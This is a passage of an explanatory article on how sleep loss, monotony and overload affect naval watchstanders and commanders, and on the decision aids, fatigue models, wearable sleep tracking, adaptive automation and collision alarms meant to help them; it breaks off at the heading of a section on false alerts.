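# Decision support and automation for tired or overloaded military watchstanders and commanders

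## Fatigue, overload and the work of watchstanders and commanders

In military use, a decision aid is software that filters data, offers a diagnosis or recommends an action, but leaves the decision to a person. Automation does some or all of the task itself. Both are now common in the work of watchstanders, who monitor sensors, displays or a ship's surroundings on a fixed shift, and of commanders, who decide what ships, aircraft and ground forces do next. The simplest aid is an alarm that sounds when another vessel comes too close. Newer aids summarise intelligence reports, draft plans or propose targets for approval.

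Armed forces want these aids for several reasons, including speed. Two recurring complaints are that watchstanders and commanders sleep too little and that their sensors produce more data than they can read. An aid that solves one of these problems can leave the other unchanged or make it worse, so it helps to start with the work and what goes wrong in it.

### Two jobs

The officer in charge of a warship's bridge at three in the morning has a radar display, a radio, a chart and lookouts who report lights. For hours, almost nothing important happens. When something does, it may be as small as another ship's light whose bearing stays constant while the distance closes, which means the two ships will collide unless one of them turns. The officer probably came on watch after broken sleep and will have maintenance, drills or paperwork to do afterward before the next chance to rest.

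The US Navy calls a watch schedule a watchbill. *The Sleep Regularity Index*, a paper on how to judge such schedules, places naval watchstanders among the shift workers with the most extreme hours. Watchstanders are divided into groups called sections, and each extra section cuts everyone's daily hours on duty. Small vessels may have only two sections. *The Effects of Individual Characteristics of the Naval Personnel on Sleepiness* describes a Finnish Navy missile boat on which two sections alternated, so everyone worked 12 hours in every 24 under both of the schedules the researchers compared.

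The second person commands from an operations centre, ashore or aboard, and rarely waits for something to happen. *Effects of Fatigue on Simulation-Based Team Decision Making Performance* (Barnes, Coovert and colleagues, 2004) describes this work as a mixture of vigilance, rapid assessment and coordinated response, often under time pressure and with uncertain information. In the simulation, one officer controls drones and other reconnaissance, another controls fighters, and a third controls bombers and jamming aircraft. They depend on one another because the fighters have to clear the way for the bombers, and the bombers need the drones to find the target. Messages arrive by voice and email while the map keeps changing, and a plan that was right at the start may be wrong forty minutes later.

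### Four conditions that go by the name of fatigue

People on ships and in headquarters tend to call everything that wears them down "fatigue", but the word covers at least four different problems that need different kinds of help.

Lost sleep is the obvious cause of fatigue. Its effects build with hours awake and with a run of short nights, and only sleep removes them. The body clock is a separate cause. Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2017), in *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation*, describe impairment as a pressure to sleep that grows with time awake and is modulated by the time of day. Someone who slept through the afternoon can therefore still be slow at four in the morning. The remedy is a better schedule, usually one that puts watch and sleep at the same hours every day. The Finnish boat's fixed schedule did this, while its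 rotating schedule moved the working hours daily. The body clock can also make it harder to recover lost sleep, because eight free hours in the middle of the day are worth less for sleep than eight at night. *The Sleep Regularity Index* points out that an off-watch period may suit sleep well or badly depending on when it falls.

Monotony can cause even a rested person at noon to begin missing rare signals within about half an hour of steady watching. Breaks and changes of task help, and a machine that does the watching may help too. Overload is the opposite problem, in which information or tasks arrive faster than a person can handle them. Sleep does not reduce the number of incoming messages, so the remedy is to reduce each person's load by adding staff, removing duties or using an effective filter.

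These conditions can occur together. The bridge officer at three in the morning has the first three at once, and the commander late in a long operation is both overloaded and short of sleep. Barnes and colleagues start from a model in which fatigue reduces a person's mental capacity while the task continues to draw on it. If that is roughly right, a workload that was manageable in the morning can become overload by midnight, even if the work hasn't changed. Relieving one condition can also cause another. Software that handles routine traffic for an overloaded operator can leave them watching a screen where little happens, waiting for the rare case that the software cannot handle.

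### The vigilance decrement

The study of monotony began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long aircrew searching for submarines by radar could watch before they began to miss contacts. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out and described it in 1948 in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. A pointer moved round a blank clock face in small steps, one a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps instead of one. The observer sat alone for two hours and had to press a key at every double jump.

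Observers missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour that followed, so most of the decline came early. This tendency to detect fewer rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, as a watch goes on is called the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that observers stayed close to their initial performance if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or if he told them after each signal whether they had caught or missed it.

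What causes it is still in dispute, and part of the dispute is about what exactly falls. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this kind of task, separates two quantities. Let H be the hit rate, the share of real signals that the observer reports, and F the false alarm rate, the share of non-signals that the observer reports by mistake. Then sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and the response criterion is

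c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A fall in d′ means that the observer has become worse at telling signal from noise. A rise in c means that the observer has become more reluctant to report anything, which is a sensible adjustment when signals turn out to be rare. Either change lowers the hit rate, so a count of missed signals cannot show which of them took place.

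For a long time, the leading explanation was that watching for rare events uses up mental resources faster than the observer can restore them, as Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). This fits the findings that people rate these dull tasks as demanding and finish them stressed, and that sensitivity falls most when events come quickly and the observer has to hold a standard of comparison in memory. Robertson, Manly and colleagues had proposed nearly the opposite in 1997, that the task gives the mind too little to do and it drifts into responding by habit. *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (Thomson, Besner and Smilek, 2015) tried to combine the two views. It proposed that the total amount of attention stays constant, but the effort needed to keep it on the task weakens, so more of it goes to mind-wandering.

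The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. If it is depletion, the watchstander needs rest. If it is underload, a more engaging task might work as well, and automating the little activity that remains is a poor idea. If much of the fall is a shift in the criterion, planting false targets among the real ones should help, much as airport security inserts images of weapons into luggage scans. All three processes probably play some part, in proportions that vary with the task. The size of the laboratory effect may also not carry over to a ship, because Mackworth's observers had a signal every two or three minutes on average, while a real lookout may go for weeks without one that matters.

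Sleepiness also causes watchstanders to miss signals. *A Survey Exploring How Watch Officers Manage Effects of Sleep Restrictions*, a study of merchant ships' officers, names it as a major cause of declining vigilance. A captain who learns that the night watch missed a contact cannot tell from the miss alone whether the watchstander needed a ten-minute break or a night's sleep.

### What lost sleep does to judgement

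For commanders, misinterpreting a signal is a more important failure than missing it. Laboratory studies long showed that sleep loss severely impaired performance on simple attention tests, but *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* notes in its review that studies of logical reasoning and complex decisions typically found minimal effects. Paul Whitney, a psychologist at Washington State University, described a "disconnect" between these minimal effects and accident reports in an interview with Ferguson for *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, the university's own account of his group's subsequent research.

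Whitney suspected that the usual tests failed to capture how situations can change partway through real decisions. With John Hinson, Hans Van Dongen and Melinda Jackson, he built a test that included such a change, which the group published as *Feedback Blunting* (2015). They kept 26 healthy adults aged 22 to 40 in a laboratory for six days and nights, and randomly assigned 13 of them to stay awake for 62 hours while the others slept normally. In the test, numbers appeared one at a time, and participants had less than a second to respond or hold back. They had to learn which numbers were "go" and which were "no go" from small imaginary gains and losses. The researchers then swapped the two sets without warning.

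Rested participants adapted to the reversal within 8 to 16 numbers. By Ferguson's account, those without sleep had almost no success even after 40. They had also found the first set harder to learn, but their performance collapsed only after the reversal. Skin sweat, a sign of emotional reaction, rose less after wins and losses in the sleep-deprived group, which is the blunting in the paper's title. Sleep loss had no significant effect on a test of working memory. The sleep-deprived group did have lapses of attention, but these could not account for the failure to adapt. The researchers think sleep-deprived people register an error but give it too little weight to change their next choice.

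Random assignment makes this good evidence that lost sleep caused the failure. It is less clear how far the finding applies aboard a ship. Thirteen people went without sleep, for far longer than most watchstanders ever do. They were laboratory volunteers with no training in the task and no decision aid.

The 2017 follow-up by Whitney and colleagues tested sleep loss closer to that of an ordinary bad night. Of 49 adults, 34 stayed awake for 31.5 hours and 15 slept. Participants saw pairs of letters, a cue and then a probe, and had to click one way for A followed by X and the other way for any other pair. After 160 trials, the target changed to B followed by Y. This time the researchers told participants about the change.

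| After the rule changed | Awake 31.5 hours | Rested |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response to the new target (B–Y) | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| False alarm on the old target (A–X) | 10.9% | 1.3% |
| False alarm on the old cue with the new probe (A–Y) | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| False alarm on the new cue with the old probe (B–X) | 23.1% | 19.7% |

Applying the formula above to the group averages in the first two rows gives a d′ of about 2.3 for the sleepless group and about 3.9 for the rested group. That is a large loss, but far smaller than the near-total failure in the 2015 experiment. The sleepless participants adopted the new rule but could not shut out the old one. The comparison is loose because the two experiments differed in time awake and in task, but it suggests that a tired person copes much better with an announced change than with one that has to be worked out from results. If so, an aid that flags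 that the situation has changed might be more useful to a tired commander than one that recommends a response. Neither experiment tested either kind of aid.

It is unclear whether this damage is separate from lapsing attention. Whitney and colleagues think it is, and they offer genetic evidence. Participants with one variant of a dopamine receptor gene kept most of their flexibility without sleep, yet their vigilance suffered like everyone else's. The finding should be replicated, because the study had only 34 sleep-deprived participants, split among three genotypes. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* suggests instead that failing attention may link lost sleep to risky choices. The use of negative feedback had already suffered by 8 hours of deprivation, whereas the effects on arousal and attention appeared consistently at 15 to 20 hours.

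Most sailors lose a few hours of sleep every night for months and seldom stay up two nights running. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* examines this more common pattern and reports a narrower impairment. People on short sleep still responded to rewards but put less effort into combining feedback over a series of trials, so they tended to favor whatever had just been rewarded. The paper presents this as a possible, selective form of the blunting that total sleep deprivation produces.

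In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then had three hours in bed. Their reaction time recovered, but their errors of anticipation (responding too soon) and inhibition (responding when they should have held back) cleared only after a full eight-hour night. A commander back from a three-hour rest may well feel quick and react quickly, but still be more likely to act when it would be better to wait.

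All of these experiments tested people one at a time, but Barnes and colleagues, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, kept whole teams awake. They studied 30 officers waiting to begin training as air battle managers, in ten teams of three. After 40 hours of preparation during the week, each team worked from Friday evening until late the next morning. The teams played eight 40-minute scenarios, one every other hour, and took cognitive tests in between. The scenarios shared a hidden structure but had different settings, so hunting missile launchers in one place was about as demanding as attacking ships in another. The score was the value of enemy losses minus the value of friendly losses.

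Scores fell by about 0.8 points (standard error 0.25) for each unit of time awake, but the researchers do not say what the unit is, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Adding oral temperature, a marker of where a person is in the daily cycle, improved the fit of their statistical model more than adding time awake and scenario had. This is consistent with treating the body clock as a separate condition, although a single overnight session cannot fully separate its effect from that of time awake because the two change together. Of the cognitive tests, only simple addition helped predict team performance.

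This preliminary report has real weaknesses. It had no rested group for comparison, so sixteen hours of nearly continuous work could account for part of the decline. The 231 cases also seem to come from only 77 team scores, each counted once for every member, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is. However, the teams should have improved with practice over eight scenarios, which would hide some of the harm. The study supports only the claim that teams, as well as individuals, get worse overnight, and it does not establish how much worse. The researchers also did not compare teams with and without machine advice. In another experiment, West Point cadets sorted items into categories without sleep, a task that is relevant to telling friend from enemy, but they too worked unaided.

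### How much sleep the US surface fleet gets

The best public figures on military sleep come from the US Navy's surface ships, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tracked sleep there since two destroyer collisions killed 17 sailors in 2017. In a representative survey of officers used for GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021), only 14 percent had slept seven hours or more a day on their latest deployment, and 67 percent had slept five or less. Meanwhile, the average shortfall in ships' required crews grew from 8 percent in October 2016 to 15 percent in September 2020.

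Two years later, GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023) reported from the Navy's own surveys that sailors across the fleet averaged 5.25 hours of sleep a day and had 6.26 hours available for it. Navy policy requires that they have at least 7.5 hours available. The figure to compare with that standard is the 6.26 hours available, not the 5.25 hours slept, so the shortfall is about an hour and a quarter. The averages are self-reported and come from a voluntary survey with a completion rate of 43 percent in fiscal year 2022. Exhausted sailors may have been less likely than others to respond, or more likely if they wanted to complain. GAO adds that studies with wearable sensors also found sleep below healthy levels, so the general finding is probably sound even if the averages are imprecise.

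Newer figures look similar. Military Times' *These Navy ships have the most sailor burnout, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey analysis by Anne Germain and Dale Russell that covers nearly 16,000 sailors from 2021 to 2024. While under way, they had 5.7 hours a day available for sleep, slept 5.4 of them, and said they needed 7.7. The samples differ, so the rise from 5.25 to 5.4 hours is not evidence of progress. More importantly, these sailors slept for nearly all the time they had. In the survey for fiscal year 2022, workload was the top reported cause of poor sleep and uncomfortable mattresses were second, but if Germain and Russell's averages are right, better mattresses would add at most about twenty minutes of sleep a day.

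Their results also show why workload and lost sleep need separate treatment. Crews of mine countermeasures ships reported the smallest sleep debt of any ship class, 2 hours a night, but also the highest job stress. Officers and senior enlisted sailors, the people nearest to command, had the highest stress of any rank and napped least. Sailors who took naps had lower odds of high stress and impaired functioning, but a survey cannot show that the naps were the reason, because people with calmer jobs may have more chances to nap.

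That survey did not include aircraft carriers, but there is no reason to think they are exempt. Cordle, a retired Navy captain, writes in the opinion piece *Towards a Fatigue Management System for the U.S. Navy* that the investigation into the carrier Harry S. Truman's 2025 collision cited fatigue as a major factor. Measuring sleep would be better than asking sailors to remember it, but the data are hard to collect at sea. For *Wearable Data Utility and Perceived Value*, Markwald, Roma and colleagues gave sleep-tracking rings to 1,362 sailors on nine destroyers in 2024 and 2025, and about a third supplied data for fewer than a quarter of the nights.

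The other services do not seem better off. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2024) notes that for more than a decade most service members in Defense Department surveys have reported sleeping six hours or fewer a night. Quick relief is unlikely, so for some years new decision aids will go to crews who are short of sleep. In the surface fleet, the engineering department and the combat systems department, which runs much of a warship's sensor and weapon equipment, have had the most trouble applying the fatigue rules because they have the greatest shortages of qualified people. The Navy told GAO that it was working on a plan to fill every required post within 15 years. By January 2026 it had put one office in charge of fatigue and expected to settle how to pay for a fatigue management system by September 2027.

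### Four places where a machine can step in

Deciding what help such a crew needs requires a more specific description than "automation". *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which most later research on the subject uses, divides a task into four stages that roughly follow how a person handles information. A machine can do much or little of the work at each stage, independently of the others.

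The first stage is gathering information, as a ship's radar does when it detects and follows contacts without an operator marking each one by hand. The second is analysing that information. A plotting aid, for example, uses successive radar positions to work out how close another vessel will come and when. The third is choosing an action. A combat system can rank incoming missiles by threat and propose which weapon to use against each. The fourth is carrying out the action, as an autopilot does when it holds the course the officer has ordered. Some weapons can perform all four stages. The Phalanx gun, a last defence against missiles, can search, track, select and fire by itself once the crew has put it in automatic mode.

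Within a stage, the machine's share of the work can vary widely. The model uses a ten-step scale for the choice of action. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. At the next few steps it lists options, then narrows them down, then suggests one. In the middle it acts if the person approves, and one step higher it acts unless the person objects in time. At the top it decides and acts, ignoring the person. The step from approval to veto matters if a watchstander has fallen asleep, because the machine will then act instead of waiting for approval.

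Researchers use "degree of automation" for the overall amount of automation, which rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on a later one. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the machine failed. This decline appeared mainly once the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already advised limiting automation at that third stage wherever a wrong decision would have serious consequences and the machine was not perfectly reliable.

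The right stage to automate depends on which of the four conditions applies. Help with gathering information suits monotony, since a machine can watch an empty screen without tiring, and help with analysis suits overload. The choice is harder for lost sleep. A tired commander has more reason than a rested one to want a recommended action, but must still notice from results when advice that was good an hour ago has stopped being good. The sleepless participants in *Feedback Blunting* failed at something very close to this. They worked without a machine, so the experiment could not show whether automated advice would have helped them or led to automation bias (letting a machine's output stand in for one's own search for evidence).

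## Predicting fatigue and adjusting how much the machine does

A crew that manages well with a given amount of automation at noon may need more help, or a different kind, at four in the morning. Commanders can predict when people will be tired and arrange the watchbill accordingly. Engineers have also tried having the machine do more or less of the work depending on the operator's condition. Both approaches need an estimate of how tired or overloaded a person is.

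### Sleep pressure and the daily rhythm

Most fatigue software is based on the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély published in 1982. Borbély (2022), in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, traces it to animal experiments that put the need for sleep in conflict with the time of day. Skeldon and Dijk (2025), in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*, give the model's current equations.

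The first process is sleep pressure, H, which runs from 0 to 1. It climbs towards 1 while a person is awake and decays towards 0 during sleep:

awake: H(t) = 1 − (1 − H₀) e^(−t/18.2)

asleep: H(t) = H₀ e^(−t/4.2)

Here t is the number of hours since the person last woke up or fell asleep, and H₀ is the pressure at that moment. Sleep removes pressure much faster than waking builds it, and 4.2 hours of sleep reduce it to about 37 percent of its starting level. The two constants come from an experiment with eight healthy people, according to *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment*.

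The second process is the body clock. In its simplest form it is a cosine, C, that equals +1 at the daily peak of wakefulness and −1 at the low point twelve hours later. Subtracting it from sleep pressure gives a single sleepiness score:

B = H − 0.12 C

With the values that Skeldon and Dijk use, the model puts a person to sleep when B reaches 0.67.

A sailor who normally sleeps from midnight to 08:00 has a sleep pressure of 0.093 on waking and 0.62 at bedtime, found by solving the two equations for a pattern that repeats every day. If the sailor stays up one night to stand watch, the pressure at 04:00, after 20 hours awake, is 1 − 0.907 × e^(−20/18.2), or 0.70. At 10:00 after an ordinary night, the sailor has been awake for two hours and the pressure is 1 − 0.907 × e^(−2/18.2), or 0.19. The table below shows the scores if the body clock is at its lowest at 04:00. The last row is for someone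 who had the same pressure on waking but reaches 20 hours awake in mid-afternoon.

| Moment | Sleep pressure H | Body clock C | Sleepiness B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:00, awake 20 hours | 0.70 | −1 | 0.82 |
| 10:00, after a full night's sleep | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 16:00, awake 20 hours | 0.70 | +1 | 0.58 |

At 04:00 the sailor is well past the point at which the model predicts sleep, and can stay awake only through what Skeldon and Dijk call "wake effort". At 16:00, a person who has also been awake for 20 hours has not reached that point. The time of the low point varies from person to person, but moving it to 06:00 changes the first two scores to 0.80 and 0.25 and does not change the conclusion.

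The model has an important weakness for naval crews who sleep too little for months, because it doesn't capture sleep loss that builds up over that long. If the sailor starts sleeping five hours a night instead of eight, sleep pressure on waking rises from 0.09 to 0.22 within about two nights and then stays there, so the model predicts no higher sleep pressure after the thirtieth short night than after the third. Skeldon and Dijk mention versions with time constants of around 45 hours, which may suit predictions of performance better, and the military tools add a separate term for accumulated sleep debt.

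### From sleep history to a watchbill

Those tools usually predict performance on the psychomotor vigilance test. A counter appears on a screen at unpredictable intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, and the person presses a button as quickly as possible. The test normally lasts ten minutes, and a response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. It measures sleepiness well but is a poor measure of the failure to adapt that Whitney's group found in sleep-deprived people, so a commander with an acceptable predicted reaction time might still fail to change an outdated plan.

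*2B-Alert Web 2.0, an Open-Access Tool for Predicting Alertness* (Reifman, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the US Army's free tool. The user enters up to a week of past sleep, the planned sleep and any caffeine, and the software plots predicted reaction times. To put these times in familiar terms, the researchers estimate that 19 hours awake slows reactions about as much as a blood alcohol concentration of 0.06 percent, and 24 hours about as much as 0.08 percent.

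The same tool can plan caffeine. For a simulated 30 hours without sleep, it planned 800 mg in four doses, the same as the Army's guidelines, but timed the doses differently. Across four simulated schedules, its plans improved mean alertness by 36 to 94 percent over the guidelines. However, the researchers calculated those gains with the same model that chose the doses, so they are the model's predictions, not measurements of soldiers' alertness. The underlying model has stronger support, since Reifman and colleagues have checked its predictions against data from nearly 1,200 people in more than 50 laboratory and field studies.

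The Navy's Optimized Watchbill Logistics tool, or OWL, applies predictions of this kind to a whole crew. According to U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command's *New OWL Tool Seeks to Improve Sleep Patterns, Boost Readiness*, OWL uses each sailor's work, watch and sleep schedules to calculate a fatigue score, then proposes a new schedule with protected blocks of sleep. The person who writes the watchbill can accept or ignore the changes. Many ships had been writing watchbills with word processors and spreadsheets, so OWL could save time even if its fatigue scores were mediocre.

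### Why the average misleads

A tool that predicts fatigue only from when people slept gives the same prediction for everyone who kept the same hours, even though sleep loss affects some people much more than others. In *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation using baseline features* (2019), Chua, Sullivan and colleagues kept 160 healthy young adults awake for at least 24 hours and found strong individual differences in how far their attention deteriorated.

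In a Navy experiment reported in *Predicting Performance during Chronic Sleep Loss*, Hartzler, Chandler and colleagues (2015) limited 24 aviation trainees to four hours in bed for four nights and tested them five times a day. They tried to predict each trainee's lapses with the Fatigue Avoidance Scheduling Tool (FAST), which the services have used widely to judge whether pilots are fit to fly. FAST on its own explained very little of the variation. This is unsurprising, because it could not distinguish between trainees who all had the same schedule.

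Predictive power rose tenfold, from a very low base, when the researchers added measures of each trainee's current state, such as mood, the speed of eye movements and lapses in a flight simulator. The formula has several inputs and was fitted to 24 people, so it needs to be tested on others before anyone relies on it. Still, the improvement makes sense, because measuring a particular person helps show how that person is coping.

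A prediction of the group's average performance can be good enough for planning. *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions* compared several models with crews in a 45-day simulated space mission, and all the models tracked average performance by day and by time of day about equally well. But after five-hour nights, average performance at midday and before bed was worse than the models predicted, so a scheduler who relied on them would have been too optimistic about crews who were short of sleep.

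Researchers are trying to fit fatigue models to individuals. *Improved Mental Acuity Forecasting with an Individualized Quantitative Sleep Model* uses a person's own sleep records and test results to estimate how strongly sleep pressure and the body clock affect that person. This requires repeated testing, which a busy watchstander may resent. A commentary by Abe (2025), *Forecasting psychomotor vigilance test performance from facial videos*, discusses an alternative that would need only a camera.

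### Rings on warships

Wearable sensors that record movement and other body signals can estimate how much a person actually slept, which can differ from what was planned. A watchbill may give a sailor seven hours to sleep, but an alarm, a repair or a noisy compartment may leave only four. *The Oura Ring Versus Medical‐Grade Sleep Studies*, a review that pooled earlier comparisons, found no significant average difference between the ring and laboratory equipment in total sleep time. The ring can still be wrong for one person on one night, and sleep is harder to measure on a rolling ship than in a bedroom. Alertness also has to be inferred from the sleep data because the ring doesn't measure it directly.

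The Naval Health Research Center runs the Navy's main project of this kind, Command Readiness, Endurance and Watchstanding (CREW). CREW began as a pilot in 2020 and uses commercial rings and watches to record sleep, activity and health data. The most detailed public account covers a trial that Markwald and colleagues ran on nine destroyers. Sailors could see their own results in a phone app. Commanding officers received a group summary every two weeks, and some shared it with the whole crew. The researchers received the data only if sailors opened the app while connected to satellite internet.

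The commanding officers used the summaries to change the hours of Wi-Fi in sleeping areas, introduce quiet hours, move drills and meetings, and check whether changes to the watchbill had improved sleep. One described clearing the ship's schedule of routine events for two days before and after passages through high-threat waters. Some said the data mostly confirmed their suspicions about which departments were struggling. Such confirmation is still useful to an officer who has to argue for a change.

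Only 27 percent of sailors supplied data for more than three-quarters of the available nights over deployments of 5 to 11 months. Sailors most often cited safety as their reason for not wearing the ring. Batteries failed, people lost rings before sailing, and connection gaps left some reports without data. The results include no comparison with similar ships that lacked the rings, so they cannot show that CREW helped anyone sleep longer or make fewer mistakes. The researchers list linking sleep data to operational data as future work.

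MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed a newer version with shipboard hubs that collect readings automatically and need no internet. It is meant to give commanders near-real-time information, which the destroyer captains had asked for. Lamkin (2026), in *NHRC Showcases CREW Fatigue Risk Monitoring System at Pentagon Lab Day*, reports that the next version will add smartwatches.

Funding has been a persistent problem. In 2023, GAO found that neither CREW nor OWL had dedicated funding to expand beyond its pilot ships, and most crews still relied on sailors' own reports of their rest. Two years later, 1,600 sailors in the Gerald R. Ford carrier strike group volunteered to wear rings on deployment. However, Military Times' *Starlink, Oura rings to help monitor sailor fatigue underway* (2025) quoted Cordle as saying that the project still had no sponsor in Washington.

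### Adaptive automation

CREW gives information to people who can change a schedule. In adaptive automation, the machine takes on more of the task when the operator shows signs of strain, then returns the extra work to the operator.

The system may measure the operator's brain activity, heart rate or eye movements, or it may track performance, such as how often the operator notices a change on a map. Software uses these measurements to estimate strain. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the machine takes over part of the operator's work, such as sorting contacts.

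If the same strain threshold governs both taking over a task and returning it, the task can pass back and forth repeatedly. When the machine takes over, the operator's workload falls and the strain reading drops, so the machine hands the task back and the workload rises again. Designers can stop this by requiring a much lower reading for the return than for the takeover, or by setting a minimum time between switches. The operator also needs to be told what happened while the machine had the task.

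The best-known test is reported in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding* (2007), by Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Operators controlled simulated drones while a neural network used their physiological signals to distinguish high from low mental workload in real time. The system helped them when the network detected high workload, and the researchers compared this with no help and with help at random times. They also compared two ways of setting the task difficulty at which help became available, one based on each operator's own limit and the other on the group average.

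Operators did better with the physiologically triggered help than with no help or help at random times. The random condition is important because any help might improve performance, whatever its timing. Limits set for each individual also worked better than limits based on the group average, much as individual measurements improved on FAST. Russell's 2005 dissertation on the same idea, *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles*, reported that aiding the operator increased mission effectiveness by 67 percent. That appears to be a comparison with no aid, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from good timing.

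Later drone simulations had mixed results. In one, operators who could switch on the help themselves at first did slightly better than operators whose physiology triggered it, although performance with the physiological trigger improved with practice. In another, automation that switched on when the operator began missing changes on a map improved detection and reduced workload more than automation that stayed on throughout. A simple trigger may therefore provide much of the benefit without electrodes.

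All of these experiments strained people with difficult tasks rather than sleep loss, so the results may not carry over to tired crews. An overloaded operator is likely to show signs of high arousal and a sleepy one signs of low arousal, so a detector trained on overload could classify a sleepy operator as having spare capacity. The rule for returning the task to the operator would also need to change. An operator can clear a backlog of messages in an hour of lighter work, but sleep pressure keeps rising meanwhile. If the operator has to recover before taking the task back, the machine may have to keep it until the next watch.

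### False readings, bad timing and hidden fatigue

Even an accurate detector produces many unnecessary takeovers if overload is rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded 5 percent of the time, and the detector correctly classifies 90 percent of overloaded minutes and 90 percent of normal ones. In 1,000 minutes, it detects 45 of the 50 overloaded minutes and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 normal ones, so about two-thirds of its 140 warnings are false. Raising the threshold reduces false warnings, but the detector then misses more real overload. The right threshold depends on what the machine takes over, because an unnecessary offer to sort the message queue does far less harm than an unnecessary change in who controls a weapon.

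Workload usually peaks when the situation is changing, which is also when a switch of control is most likely to confuse the operator about who is doing what. A tired operator is probably at greater risk, since in *Feedback Blunting* sleep-deprived people coped badly with unannounced changes. Announcing the switch should help, but it adds a message to an already overloaded channel. Suddenly returning a task to the operator is also a problem because people perform worse by hand after a period of automation.

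Monitoring also depends on what sailors will accept. Commanding officers in the destroyer trial wanted to check on individuals, and one wanted names so that he could replace a tired helmsman before a difficult passage. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, describing a 2024 CREW trial with about 200 sailors, also listed identifying individuals at high risk of fatigue as one use of the data. This makes sense for safety, but it gives sailors a reason to take the ring off. Someone who appears on a list may lose a qualification or a post, and in a short-handed department a friend may have to stand the extra watch. Military Times noted that the Navy had not settled whether it could require sailors to wear the devices.

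Hidden fatigue also distorts the data. If the most tired sailors are the least likely to wear a ring, the group average will make the crew look more rested than it is. Self-reports are no more reliable. Elena Wirz, a former naval officer who manages OWL for its developer, thinks junior sailors may be unwilling to discuss fatigue with their leaders, and Hartzler and colleagues note that people judge their own fatigue poorly even when they are honest. Markwald and colleagues recommend assuring sailors that nobody will use the data to punish them. Group reports protect privacy further and may be enough for scheduling. Adaptive automation cannot work from group reports because it has to respond to the person at the console. However, it could discard its readings at the end of each watch, which would remove much of the reason to fear it.

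### Naps, rosters and more people

Simple remedies such as naps reduce the fatigue itself. In the worked example, a 90-minute nap at 21:00 would lower the sailor's score at 04:00 from 0.82 to 0.67. This estimate is favourable because the equations assume that the sailor falls asleep at once and wakes up fully alert, but the improvement is large for an hour and a half of sleep. Navy policy already allows crews to split the required 7.5-hour sleep opportunity into six hours and a 90-minute nap. A nap won't restore everything, since the study of three-hour recovery sleep found that quick reactions return before the ability to hold back a response.

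Better rosters can help without adding sleep. On one aircraft carrier, the reactor department worked five hours on and ten off. Its sailors slept about seven hours a day and still reported excessive fatigue, probably in part because a 15-hour cycle moves watch and sleep to a different time every day. In 2017, the U.S. Navy required surface ships to use watch rotations that follow the body clock, and the Naval Postgraduate School has been using wearables and questionnaires to see how well they work.

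Caffeine can help after a single bad night but is a poor substitute for these changes. According to *Sleep in the United States Military*, laboratory research found that countermeasures stop working after three days of less than six hours' sleep a night. Many sailors sleep less than that for whole deployments.

Naps and good rosters both depend on having someone else to stand the watch, so the shortage of people limits both. GAO reports that when the Navy based its projections on what ships need, and not only on funded posts, it found that it would need 3,000 to 10,000 more personnel over the next 30 years. Recruiting more people is slow and expensive, but it reduces overload as well as lost sleep.

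No published trial appears to have compared adaptive automation with any of these remedies on a tired crew. Until one does, fatigue software is best justified for helping people arrange sleep. OWL can find a free hour for a nap, and CREW can show whether the sailor slept during it. Adaptive automation makes more sense for overload, especially short bursts that nobody could have planned for in the roster.

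## Automated monitoring and alerts on watch

Even with a good roster, somebody has to watch the radar at four in the morning. Alarms can reduce the work of watching, but they also add work because the watchstander has to judge each one, and most alarms about rare events are false.

### From an echo to an alarm

A collision alarm starts with radar echoes. Software picks out the echoes that probably come from solid objects rather than waves or rain. A tracker then links the echoes from one sweep to the next and estimates each object's course and speed. On ships, the automatic radar plotting aid (ARPA) does this. The operator can start a track by putting a cursor on an echo and pressing a button, or can set time and distance limits within which the ARPA starts tracks automatically.

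The software then gives each track a score. For collisions, the score is the closest point of approach, meaning how near the other ship will come if neither ship changes course or speed. If r is the other ship's position relative to one's own and v is its relative velocity, then

time to closest approach: t = −(r · v) / |v|²

distance at closest approach: d = |r + v t|

The alarm sounds when the predicted closest distance to another ship and the time until it gets there both fall below limits the crew has chosen. For example, a ship six nautical miles ahead and one mile to the side, closing at 30 knots on a parallel course, will be nearest in 12 minutes, at a distance of one mile. But if the tracker has the direction of its relative motion wrong by five degrees, the true distance could be half a mile or a mile and a half. A crew that sets its distance limit at one mile will therefore get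 alarms for some ships that pass safely and no alarm for some that come within a mile.

Errors early in the chain matter most because no later step can correct them. If nobody has started a track on an approaching ship, the software has nothing to score and the alarm stays silent, as it would if no ship were there.

### Why most alerts are false

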